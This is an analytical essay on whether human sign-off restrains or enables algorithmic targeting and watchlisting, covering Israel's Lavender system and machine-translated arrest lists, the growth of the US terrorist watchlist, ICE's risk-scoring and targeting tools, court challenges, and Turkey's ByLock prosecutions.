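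The military also told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as "Col. Yoav", appears to contradict this. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

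The official position has since shifted. Ben Kimon (2026), in *The Technology at the Centre of the NAZA Storm*, a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, reports that Israeli security officials now confirm the use of various algorithms to incriminate targets. They say that at least two people are always involved, an intelligence officer who approves the target and a commander in the operations branch who then approves the attack. If both have to agree, this is stricter than the procedure B. described. But the commander may only be deciding whether to strike a man whom the intelligence officer has already declared a militant, and then only one person has reviewed the algorithm's flag.

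### Design and practice

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) argues that both sides may be telling the truth. The military describes what the tools were designed to do and how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of a war that took everyone by surprise. A tool built to give analysts a starting point came to be used to validate targets. Elliott notes that the military doesn't explicitly deny the reported 20-second reviews.

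Elliott supports this with the military's own announcements. In the first 100 hours of its air campaign, the air force struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had at most 50 lawyers, and Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were assessing targets at any one time. He finds it implausible that so few people could review so many targets diligently.

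His figures leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is tight when lives are at stake but 50 times as long as B. says he spent. The army had also approved some of the targets, such as known rocket launch sites, before the war. The tempo shows that reviewers were in a hurry, but they may still have been reviewing the targets. Mimran and a colleague, Gal Dahan, report that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the targets a machine proposes, though they give no rate.

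Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied to Elliott. He had reviewed thousands of targets, and his objections had several times averted strikes that would have killed civilians. But he considers a lawyer's review of every file a best practice for quieter conflicts, not a requirement in large-scale combat. He also objected that Elliott had accepted unnamed sources uncritically. Cox's experience shows that a reviewer with time and expertise can prevent civilian deaths, which makes the officers' account more troubling if it is accurate.

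Elliott's version resembles the overload explanation, in which a well-meaning agency cannot keep up with the volume. The officers describe something more deliberate. They say that the army tested the program, learned that one in ten of its choices was wrong, and then dropped the requirement to check the intelligence. An overwhelmed army might do that, but it would be choosing nominal review rather than drifting into it.

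### Who needed the approvals

Ben Daniel (2026) makes the strongest version of the critics' argument about legitimacy in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writing that AI gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of discrete, legally defensible decisions". Attacks are assessed one at a time under international humanitarian law, so an army can approve each strike individually while the total becomes enormous.

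The essay is an opinion piece, but it recounts an exchange that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth first reported. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, told ministers that the army had bombed 1,500 targets so far. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't bombed 5,000. Halevi replied that the army hadn't approved that many targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bomb with everything he had. By the 35th day, the army had announced 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

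If the report of this exchange is accurate, approval was a real constraint at first. The politician in charge was willing to proceed without it, but the army wasn't. The approvals therefore seem to have mattered most to people inside the army, who would not bomb a target until it had been approved. Once software could supply the names and 20 seconds was enough to approve them, this requirement no longer constrained anyone. This supports the claim that cursory review makes lists easier to expand. The 15,000 targets are weaker evidence, because they also included buildings, which a separate program called the Gospel helped to select.

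Israeli officials have also repeatedly cited human control when defending the systems to outsiders, in the 2023 lecture, the 2024 statement and the 2026 briefing. Chinese officials had less reason to do this. Israel has courts, a critical press and allies who sell it weapons, and any of them could challenge an openly automatic process. It is harder to show that the assurances convinced anybody. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes the veneer of rationality to the systems themselves, not to the people who approve their output. Other experts in the same article reject the idea that the machine decided anything that mattered, since commanders chose the threshold, the civilian allowance and the policy of bombing homes.

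### Arrests from machine-translated conversations

Unit 8200 was training a large language model on Palestinians' conversations. This model is closer to the ministry's system than Lavender is, because it processes messages. Its training data included about 100 billion words of Arabic. +972 Magazine also reported in 2025 that the army was already using smaller language models in the occupied West Bank.

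According to intelligence sources, these models identify Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or use words that suggest "troublemaking". The army has also used them to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. The models transcribe conversations and translate them into Hebrew, so commanders who don't know Arabic can read them without the unit's language specialists and choose whom to arrest from a growing list of suspects.

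A commander who reads the whole conversation has more information than an analyst with a two-sentence summary. But if the translation turns "blow the roof off" into a reference to explosives, he can't catch the mistake because he can't read the original Arabic. Removing the specialists made the process faster, but they were the people best placed to notice a joke. The recordings may well survive, so an Arabic speaker could often check the original if anyone required it. BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation, cites Guardian reporting that Unit 8200 has stored a vast archive of calls on Microsoft's cloud service since 2022.

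There may be little reason to require stronger evidence. Sources said that vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a six-month prison term that the army can extend, imposed without charge or trial on undisclosed evidence. One source said the demand for arrests sometimes comes simply from a division commander who "wants 100 arrests per month" in his area. Under such a target, a commander who rejects one name needs to find another. Several sources were less worried about the models' accuracy than about the number of arrests the models made possible.

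Another source said the same data could be used to track human rights activists or monitor Palestinian building work. The military declined to answer specific questions and said only that "a rigorous process led by professionals" governs its use of technology.

### Six officers, 24 soldiers and a spreadsheet

The Xinjiang documents are easier to authenticate than to interpret. James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents, judged the China Cables "very authentic", and Human Rights Watch was able to call a number from the Aksu list. But whoever leaked the documents chose which ones to release. The documents also record outcomes and reasons, but contain almost nothing about how officials persuaded each other or what they feared.

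The Gaza testimony has the opposite weakness, because the six officers describe the pressure and the shortcuts vividly but can't establish how common those shortcuts were. They also contradict one another about the army as a whole, perhaps because each knew only his own unit. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one source said the army added everyone on them to the tracking system some weeks later. Another officer, E., claimed that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs.

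The sources also had an interest in how the story was told, because someone who approved the bombing of hundreds of homes may prefer to believe that the machine had already made the decision. But several admitted to things that reflect badly on them, and B. said he gave his interview partly because he thought the policy would endanger Israelis in the long run.

The new film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, adds more witnesses. It won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026, and the Guardian released it free online on 7 December. It draws on 24 anonymous testimonies, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). Manning's *A genocide from the inside* (2026) says the directors digitally altered the soldiers' faces and voices, and mentions a ten-page Israeli rebuttal.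 One witness claims that the army approved an attack expected to kill 500 civilians. A senior military official told Ben Kimon that this figure was baseless and that the expected civilian deaths in approved attacks reached only a few dozen.

Twenty-four witnesses are better than six, but they aren't a fully independent check, because Yuval Abraham both wrote the Lavender investigation and co-directed the film, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the same people appear in both. Legal assessments also rely on the officers' testimony. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. How far readers accept that finding depends heavily on whether they believe the officers.

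*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. That is unlikely, but the reported 20-second review time could be checked with much less access. If the system recorded when each name reached an officer and when he approved it, the military could release those two times for a random sample of targets without identifying anyone.

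## United States records on watchlists and immigration targeting

Officers described quick approvals in Gaza during a war that would have lengthened the army's target list anyway. The American terrorism watchlist, which has existed for more than twenty years, shows how much a list of suspects can grow when officials, rather than a machine, nominate the people on it.

### From 120,000 people to two million

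The watchlist started on 1 December 2003 with about 120,000 people. An official quoted in The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) put it at about 700,000 in November 2013. According to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023), it had 1.16 million by 2017 and about 2 million by the end of 2023. The list therefore grew by roughly 58,000 people a year in its first decade. Assuming the 2017 figure is from the middle of that year, it then grew by about 130,000 a year, both from 2013 to 2017 and from 2017 to 2023.

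People often misread figures about the list. In 2014 the Associated Press reported, from court filings, that the government had added 1.5 million names in five years. PBS described the same figure, which the government had disclosed in a Virginia lawsuit over the no-fly list, as the number of nominations. The official told The Intercept that the total also included small pieces of information about people already listed. A Senate committee later counted at least 1.8 million "records" (The Washington Times, 2023), some of them for people whom nobody had determined to be terrorists.

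Even with these uncertainties, the list grew about seventeenfold in twenty years. Human nomination and human approval were no obstacle to that.

### Who nominates and who approves

A listing usually starts with an official reading raw intelligence or a case file. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016) calls such officials "originators". If the suspicion concerns international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger, classified database of suspects. That database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. The center passes eligible names to the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers. Only the FBI can nominate people suspected of purely domestic terrorism, and it sends those names directly to the Threat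 Screening Center.

The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision in both cases. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that officials are supposed to reject a nomination at any step if it doesn't meet the criteria.

The volume of nominations shouldn't have made proper review impossible. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 1.5 million nominations would have taken 150,000 hours a year over five years, or the work of about 80 full-time reviewers. A government that considers the list essential to national security can afford that.

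Even with half an hour, a reviewer can judge only what is in the file. CBS News describes a Stanford doctoral student who fought for nine years before the FBI admitted that an agent had listed her by ticking the wrong box. The form looked properly completed, so anyone who checked it afterwards would have had little chance of noticing the mistake, as with the model's summary of the schoolteacher's message.

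Even if the Threat Screening Center accepted nearly every nomination, that alone wouldn't prove its review was nominal, because the offices that nominate people are supposed to apply the same criteria first. Better evidence would be how often the center rejected names that an earlier office had approved, and whether it had found something that office missed.

### A standard with exceptions

The usual standard for adding someone to the watchlist is "reasonable suspicion". Officials must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaging in terrorism, has done so or intends to, or is preparing for it or aiding it. The No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, also requires a particular kind of threat, such as an attack on an aircraft or the capability to carry out a violent act of terrorism.

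This standard is deliberately low. Russ Travers, who helped create the watchlist, told CBS News that a listing doesn't mean someone is a terrorist, only that an agency thinks "this person needs a closer look". A conscientious reviewer could therefore approve listing many harmless people without misapplying the standard.

The watchlist also has a category called "exceptions" for people who don't meet even that standard but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. GAO found that American citizens in this category can lose travel benefits such as expedited airport screening, while permanent residents may face closer immigration checks. According to the Senate committee, the exceptions included relatives of terrorists, people the military had detained and people associated with international crime.

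Exceptions let a watchlist expand without anyone lowering the main standard or approving names carelessly. If an exception covers suspects' relatives, for example, a reviewer can add a man after correctly confirming only that he is a suspect's brother.

### What a second look found

Redress cases come closest to an audit of earlier approvals. Travellers who have trouble at an airport or border can complain to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and officials then reconsider any listing. GAO examined complaints from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Of roughly 20,000, only 289 had anything to do with the watchlist, and 21 of those came from people whom officials had confused with somebody on it. The other 268 people were actually listed:

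| Result of the second look | People | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 171 | 64% |
| **Removed** | 88 | 33% |
| **Moved to a less restrictive part of the list** | 9 | 3% |

About a third of the people on the list who complained came off it. That is a high share for entries that officials had already approved, but it doesn't mean that a third of the original approvals were wrong. Some people may have belonged on the list when officials added them and later cut their ties with a suspect. People who complain probably have better cases than those who don't, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for all 2 million people on the list.

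The true error rate could also be higher than these cases suggest, because the second review isn't independent. The Threat Screening Center helps review its own list, often using information from the agency that made the nomination. Americans have far more protection than most people on the list. US citizens and permanent residents made up less than 1 per cent of the larger classified database in 2020.

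In GAO's sample, nearly all the complaints had causes unrelated to the watchlist, such as random screening, and most of the rest came from people who were on it. DHS had earlier given a different impression, telling CBS News that 98 per cent of people who complained were "false positives" whose names resembled those of listed people. Attributing complaints to similar names makes the list itself sound more accurate than it may be.

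### An order about cartels

The clearest recent case of a political decision widening the watchlist is the treatment of drug cartels as terrorists. In 2025 an order by President Trump led the government to designate cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. The FBI told The Washington Times (2025) that this allowed it to add their members to the watchlist. By September 2026 the administration had designated 21 criminal groups in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to WFTV's *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America grows*.

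Giaritelli (2026) reported in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* that Customs and Border Protection was on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists along the borders with Canada and Mexico that year, and attributed a sixteenfold increase to the cartel designations. Victor Manjarrez, a former senior Border Patrol official, told The Washington Times that people from Mexican cartel families had previously crossed "without much fanfare". The same people now triggered matches in the terrorism database, although their behaviour may not have changed.

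The number of encounters depends on who tries to cross as well as on who is listed. Some of the increase may also come from relabelling. In 2023 the group of agencies that oversees the terrorism watchlist already kept a separate list of about 40,000 people, aimed mainly at American gangs with international ties. Adding some of them to the watchlist would make it longer without creating many new suspects.

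The sixteenfold increase didn't require a new algorithm or more careless reviewers, because officials changed who counted as a terrorist and even a diligent reviewer had to follow the new definition. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, also announced in *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* that the National Counterterrorism Center had "surge[d] resources and personnel" in response to the president's order. With more staff, the center could add names without spending less time on each one.

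Trump's order also had precedents abroad. Statewatch notes that a 2019 UN Security Council resolution called on states to address links between terrorists and organised crime, and that a bill proposed in Peru in 2025 would extend the definition of terrorism in the same direction. Governments can widen a category this way whether or not anyone reviews the names listed under it.

### Names that nobody removes

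A watchlist also grows when old entries stay on it. National security officials admitted to CBS News that some people should probably come off the watchlist, but said they lacked the staff to audit every file regularly. Travers was sure that the database contained many people who had died without the government knowing.

At 30 minutes a file, checking 2 million people once would take a million hours, or about a year's work for 550 full-time staff. Staff also have the same reason as the analyst to be cautious, since an inquiry could blame them for removing someone who later carried out an attack but would be unlikely to blame them for leaving a dead man on the list.

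Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose officials nominate *N* new people a year, reviewers accept a share *a* of them, and officials remove a share *r* of the whole list each year. The list stops growing when additions equal removals, which happens at a size of

*L* = *aN* ÷ *r*.

With 200,000 nominations a year, the results would be:

| Share of nominations accepted | Share of the list removed each year | Eventual size |
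|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 2% | 9.5 million |
| **80%** | 2% | 8 million |
| **95%** | 10% | 1.9 million |
| **10%** | 2% | 1 million |

These rates are invented, not estimates for the American list. They show that somewhat stricter approval does little to shrink the list if almost nobody is removed. Rejecting one nomination in five instead of one in twenty makes the eventual list only 16 per cent smaller. Removing 10 per cent of entries a year instead of 2 per cent makes it 80 per cent smaller.

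The last row is closer to what software would produce. Experienced officials have usually discarded the weakest cases before they nominate anyone, so a reviewer may have few left to reject. When only 8 per cent of the software's flags are correct, as in the earlier example, a careful reviewer should reject about nine in ten. Careless approval would then expand the list far more than it does with officials' nominations. The watchlist's history therefore doesn't show that sign-off is unimportant when software chooses the names.

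Stricter rules can sometimes prevent errors that individual reviewers miss. The FBI told CBS News in 2023 that it had begun to require more identifying information for each person on the watchlist and would remove existing entries that fell short. That should reduce mistaken identity, because a record with only a common name can match many travellers. But it wouldn't remove an innocent person whose date of birth, photograph and fingerprints were on file.

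### A score that fed on itself

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, has used software to assess individuals much more directly. Its Hurricane Score estimated how likely people in its Alternatives to Detention programme were to abscond. The programme supervises people outside detention while their immigration cases continue.

*DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes DHS as saying that officers "may then consider this score, along with many other factors" when they decide whether someone's level of supervision is still appropriate. This gives officers wide discretion but doesn't require them to find out what produced the score.

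One input to the risk classification was how much monitoring a person had already received. Mackler (2026) explains in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that closer supervision made someone more likely to be classified as high-risk, which could then justify even closer supervision.

Suppose two people each get 35 points for the facts of their cases, and neither has missed an appointment. The score adds 10 points for every level of monitoring, and officers raise the level for anyone who scores above 50. The first person starts on level 1, scores 45 and stays there. The second starts on level 2, perhaps because a busy office had only that equipment available. She scores 55, moves to level 3 and then scores 65.

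An officer who checked every fact in the second person's file would find no errors. To catch the problem, he would have to know that the monitoring had added 20 of her 55 points and ask why she was put on level 2. If he moved her down to level 1, her next score would fall to 45, and that one decision could stop the loop. Approving the higher level would create evidence for the next increase.

Past supervision can be a sensible input to the score. If an officer originally chose level 2 because the woman had missed two hearings, the level contains useful information about her. But the score may count the missed hearings twice, once directly and once through the officer's response to them. Mackler gives no figures for how many people officers moved to closer supervision because of the loop, so the case shows a flaw in the design but not how much harm it caused. The case also concerns how closely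 ICE watched people already in the programme, not how many people ICE added to it.

### When a human role exempts a tool

ICE uses ImmigrationOS to combine government records with commercial data and help decide whom to pursue first. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the software company Palantir received $30 million in April 2025 to build the platform. Mackler argues that a human nominally remains in the loop but that this safeguard fails if review becomes a formality. Mackler doesn't report how often officers reject the platform's priorities, so the article doesn't establish that this has happened with ImmigrationOS.

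DHS's account of ELITE, a related Palantir tool, is better evidence of how an agency can benefit from giving humans a role. Hendrix reports that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. Agents can use it to find neighbourhoods to raid. DHS nevertheless did not classify ELITE as "high-impact" in its January 2026 inventory of AI tools, saying that officials don't rely mainly on the tool's output when they make decisions that seriously affect people.

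If an officer makes the decision, DHS can treat the tool as support only, even though the tool determined which people and addresses the officer saw. This resembles the effect of the word "solely" in European data protection law. DHS uses almost the same wording to describe another tool, which searches social media. It says the tool's output is "not solely used for action or decision making" and that analysts check possible matches manually.

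The classification matters because tools that affect people's rights face stricter requirements. Federal guidance from 2024 called for agencies to test these tools in real-world conditions and assess their accuracy and bias before deploying them. According to Mackler, DHS's inspector general found that the department hadn't done enough to show that its AI systems met such requirements.

DHS deemed 55 of the 238 AI uses in the inventory high-impact. It presumed that another 49 were high-impact but then decided that they weren't, exempting nearly half of the 104 uses in these two groups. Some of the exemptions may be reasonable, and ELITE's justification may not apply to the others. But DHS used the limited role of ELITE's output to keep it out of the stricter category. That supports the claim that human involvement makes machine-assisted targeting easier to expand, although it doesn't show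 that ICE would have abandoned ELITE if DHS had classified it differently.

Hendrix also found that more than 80 per cent of the inventory's risk management fields were empty. Most of these blanks may be allowed. If agencies have to complete the fields only for high-impact uses, they could leave them blank for 183 of the 238 entries, or 77 per cent. In that case, an agency that decides a tool isn't high-impact may not have to tell the public how it was tested.

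ELITE's confidence score raises the same problem as facial recognition in London, where checking someone's identity didn't show whether he belonged on the watchlist. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, explains that the score reflects how recent and accurate the information about a person is likely to be, and that ICE pays private investigators to verify that information. An investigator who visits an address can establish that a man lives there, but not that ICE ought to arrest him.

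### A flag the interviewer can't mention

US Citizenship and Immigration Services, another DHS agency, uses a program called Asylum Text Analytics to flag applications for extra scrutiny. It also monitors the lawyers and others who prepare applications as a network. Mackler reports that the agency expanded the program nationally before officials approved the privacy assessment that federal law requires.

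Asylum officers are unusually well placed to check a flag because they interview the applicant. If the program flagged two applications for similar wording, an officer could ask both applicants who had helped them write their statements, and might learn that they used the same interpreter. But officers need special authorisation to raise AI-derived findings in an interview, and the agency doesn't tell applicants about the flag.

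The restriction may protect investigations into organised fraud, since a forger who knows what the program detects can change the wording. It also makes an honest explanation harder to obtain, because an officer could spend two hours with an applicant and still be unable to ask the question that would resolve the suspicion.

### Thirty contractors and eight billion posts

ICE was planning a round-the-clock social media monitoring operation with nearly 30 contractors, and it had also bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. Mackler concludes that thirty people can't meaningfully review that many posts.

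Contractors need to review only the posts that the software flags, so their workload depends on how many it flags. If all thirty contractors worked an eight-hour shift every day, they could review 720 flags a day at 20 minutes each, or 43,200 at 20 seconds each. The first rate would allow the platform to flag about one post in 11 million, and the second about one in 185,000.

ICE's records would support the critics' argument if they showed that leads multiplied while the number of contractors and their hours stayed the same. The 8 billion figure is the platform's processing capacity, so it can't show whether this has happened.

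ICE has hired 13 companies to find people at their homes or workplaces. Each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, for a maximum of 650,000 in total. At half an hour per case, that maximum would require about 2,150 full-time staff. Thirteen large contractors might have that many people, so the caseload alone doesn't prove that their checks are superficial. The companies' staffing and the number of cases they send back as mistaken would be much better evidence.

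Three unions representing graduate student workers filed *UAW v. Department of State* in October 2025. The lawsuit gives a rare description of people working on a social media surveillance programme, though only from the plaintiffs' side. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, the unions allege that DHS created a "Tiger Team" of intelligence analysts to develop a factual record about disfavoured speakers.

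If the allegation is true, the analysts were building cases rather than testing whether a flag was justified. An analyst who starts with a student's name and searches for incriminating posts may work hard and still never look for evidence in the student's favour. The complaint also describes a programme in which human effort was central, which fits poorly with the idea of an official approving names without reading anything. It doesn't establish how many names the analysts rejected or whether they were free to reject any.

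Officials may not have checked Mahmoud Khalil's immigration status before ICE agents went to arrest the Columbia University student and pro-Palestinian activist. Mackler recounts that DHS first claimed his student visa had been revoked and then that his green card had, which suggests that officials may have begun with the wrong document.

### More money and more data

The agencies' resources grew at the same time as their software changed. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that ICE's budget rose from $9.8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $85.1 billion in 2025. DHS has also paid Palantir more than $113 million to combine information from sources such as the tax authority and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Previously, ICE had to search for people in separate databases, and it could not always get access to them.

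An agency with that much new money would probably pursue more people even if it banned AI and gave reviewers an hour per name. Cheaper data has a similar effect, because once officials have paid to link tax records to addresses, looking up one more person costs almost nothing.

DHS's AI inventory also grew by almost 40 per cent between July 2025 and January 2026, and ICE added 24 new uses of AI. Better disclosure can account for part of such an increase. Mackler notes that ICE was operating roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed only 23. Listing the roughly 19 missing tools would have increased ICE's total by about 80 per cent, even if ICE had adopted no new ones.

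Demand for new names can come from inside an agency too. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, reported that a contractor was advertising for an analyst to join a "watchlisting team" supporting ICE. The analyst would both nominate people and review submitted nominations, though not necessarily their own. Someone whose employer won a contract to expand a watchlist has little reason to reject most nominations as unjustified. DHS denied that it runs a database of "domestic terrorists", and the advertisement does not specify which watchlist the analyst would work on.

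### Isolating the effect of the sign-off

None of these records can isolate the effect of human sign-off from the effects of political orders, money, data and the failure to remove old names. Comparing offices that faced the same pressures but reviewed names differently could isolate it.

Suppose two regional offices each add 1,000 people a month to a list. The government then widens the definition of a suspect and gives both offices the same new data. The first office also replaces its 20-minute reviews with a 20-second approval, and its monthly additions rise to 1,800. The second keeps its old procedure, and its additions rise to 1,500. It would be wrong to blame the faster sign-off for all 800 extra names in the first office. Its estimated effect is

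(1,800 − 1,000) − (1,500 − 1,000) = 300 names a month.

This comparison works only if the two offices would otherwise have grown at the same rate. An office near the border might have received far more flags than one inland. An agency could address this by introducing the new procedure at twenty offices in a random order, while keeping staff, software and definitions the same. It should also re-review a sample of names, because the extra 300 might include real threats that the slower office hadn't reached yet.

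That comparison would measure the effect of careless review relative to careful review. Critics also claim that the appearance of human control encourages expansion, which requires a comparison with no review at all:

| Procedure | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| **Software adds every flag automatically** | How large the list becomes without human sign-off |
| **An official approves flags in seconds** | Whether a nominal sign-off changes the list or wins support for expanding it |
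| **An official examines the evidence** | How many names real review keeps off the list |

If the first two procedures produced the same names from the same flags, the quick sign-off would have no effect as a filter. It could still make the list grow if managers who could cite an official's sign-off asked for lower thresholds more often, or if lawyers and legislators granted their requests more readily. So researchers would have to count those requests and approvals as well as the names.

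No agency should automatically add people to a live list for an experiment. It could test how well each of the three procedures filters by running them all on copies of the same flags and keeping the results from border police. Researchers could study the political effect by showing officials proposals for a new category of suspect that differ only in the promised review. Actual requests from agencies that introduced sign-off at different times would be stronger evidence, provided the agencies had similar budgets and orders.

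The American watchlist offers a way to test whether an extra layer of review improves accuracy. Names of people suspected of international terrorism pass through the National Counterterrorism Center before they reach the Threat Screening Center, while names of purely domestic suspects come directly from the FBI. An auditor with access to both sets of files could compare how often the Threat Screening Center rejects names from each route, and how often officials later remove people because the original information was wrong. The two groups of suspects differ, so the auditor would need to match cases with similar evidence. If names from the longer route were no more accurate after matching, the extra office's approval would be adding little protection against errors.

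## Court challenges by people placed on lists

People on the American watchlist can sue if a complaint to the Department of Homeland Security fails. A court can demand reasons and documents that an agency would never volunteer, so a lawsuit should reveal whether a human reviewer approved a listing without really examining it. Critics nevertheless expect the reviewer's approval to protect the agency in court as well.

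### What an agency can do with an approval

Suppose the schoolteacher somehow learns that she is on the list and sues the interior ministry. Her lawyer argues that nobody read her message, and the ministry produces a log marked "approved". Courts generally presume that officials did their jobs properly until someone shows otherwise. American lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. The ministry's records would show how long the analyst took and whether he opened the message, but a judge who presumes the analyst did his job may see no reason to make the ministry hand over those records.

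The judge may also defer to the analyst as an expert. This is often sensible, because judges are not trained to predict violence and a wrong guess could get people killed. But deference makes sense only if the analyst used his expertise, which is unlikely in a review that lasted eleven seconds.

If the lawyer asks for the model's error rate and the reasons for the threshold of 80, the ministry can reply that the software only advised the analyst, who made the decision. It can then argue that the software is irrelevant to the case and can stay secret. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores and lost, but another court might accept it.

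The ministry could also give in by deleting the entry, saying that an analyst had made a mistake, and sending the analyst for training. The teacher would have what she wanted and the judge might have nothing left to decide, but the threshold would keep producing false flags about other people.

The main obstacles to getting into court have nothing to do with whether a human signed off on the listing. Agencies seldom tell people that they are on a list. When someone asks, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny it, and when someone sues, it can try to keep the evidence secret. Courts also limit who may sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they could only speculate that the government would intercept their calls. An organisation can sometimes sue for its members, as the unions challenging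 social media surveillance of students are trying to do, but it still has to show that somebody suffered harm.

In an invented example, a ministry wrongly lists 1,000 people, one in 20 finds out, and half of those can show enough harm to sue. Secrecy and the rules on who may sue therefore stop 975 people, and 25 cases reach a judge. If judges would rule for 15 of the 25 without a human reviewer's sign-off but for only 10 with one, five people lose because of the sign-off. Those five cases matter more than the comparison with 975 suggests, because a single ruling against the threshold could help everyone on the list.

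A simple test of a real case is whether the court would have ruled differently if no official had approved the name.

### Three American cases

In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen Americans who had been unable to board flights challenged the No Fly List. When they complained, the government refused to confirm or deny that they were on it. Officials were supposed to review names before listing them and again after a complaint, but Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon held that these reviews were not enough. The reviewers worked from a one-sided record, because people who didn't know the accusation couldn't answer it. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and, as far as national security allowed, why.

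The human review didn't save the procedure, and it probably didn't hurt the plaintiffs' case. A fully automatic list would have had the same defect if the people on it received no notice.

The government then began telling Americans who filed complaints whether they were on the No Fly List and, where it thought it could, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. The head of the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, became responsible for the final decision. A federal appeals court accepted the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), although the government could still withhold some reasons.

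*Elhady v. Kable* (2021) concerned the much larger watchlist, which can lead to searches, questioning and long delays but doesn't by itself stop anyone from flying. A trial judge ruled in 2019 that the government had denied 23 American citizens due process. The appeals court reversed, holding that such delays and inconvenience did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects. It therefore didn't have to decide whether the procedure for getting off the list was fair, and its ruling did not depend on officials having approved the names.

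The teacher's chances in an American court would therefore depend heavily on what happened to her at the airport, even if the same careless click had put her on both lists. Her case would resemble *Latif* if she could no longer fly at all, and *Elhady* if an officer held her for two hours and let her go.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to help take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant and reported on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused and later sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list and argued that the case was over. An official also declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information", and a trial judge accepted this as enough to dismiss the case.

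The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The declaration left the government free to list Fikre again if, for example, he repeated whatever had first led it to list him. The justices also held the government to the same demanding standard as a private defendant who promises to stop the conduct being challenged. This makes it harder for an agency to end a lawsuit by correcting one entry. The ruling allowed Fikre's case to continue but didn't decide whether the government had been wrong to list him or what evidence he could see.

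### A list of app users

The defendants in Turkey's ByLock trials got a hearing without a struggle because prosecutors charged them. Their cases show how judges treat a list once its existence is public.

On 15 July 2016, members of the Turkish armed forces attempted a coup, and more than 250 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States, and prosecutors charged many of them with belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. Turkey's National Intelligence Agency concluded that only members of the organisation used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that first appeared in 2014. According to Statewatch, Turkish courts consistently treated involvement in the ByLock network as enough to convict someone without other evidence.

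The authorities built the list by matching records, a much simpler technique than the language model in the teacher's case. The European Court of Human Rights described the steps in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The intelligence agency obtained data from ByLock's server and identified nine internet addresses that the server used. Investigators searched phone and internet companies' records for connections to those addresses, then matched each connection to a subscriber. By March 2017 the list covered 129,862 users.

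A connection record shows that a device reached a server, but not why. An app called Mor Beyin, or "Purple Brain", had been connecting people's phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. DW reported that the Ankara prosecutor's office announced in December 2017 that it had used similarities in connection data to identify 11,480 phone numbers whose users had reached ByLock unwittingly. If all of them were on the March list, they made up almost 9 per cent of it. Nearly 1,000 of these people were in jail. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Istanbul court releases daily Cumhuriyet staff member İper in ByLock case*, reported that one newspaper employee, Emre İper, went free after 267 days.

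An official who checked one of these files on its own could have found an accurate record of a real connection. The mistake seems to have become visible only when someone compared many records. A second source of evidence would also have helped. Turkey's Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal appeals, later found no such risk where investigators had also identified the person's account on ByLock's server. Mor Beyin could create a connection, but its victims had never chosen a ByLock username.

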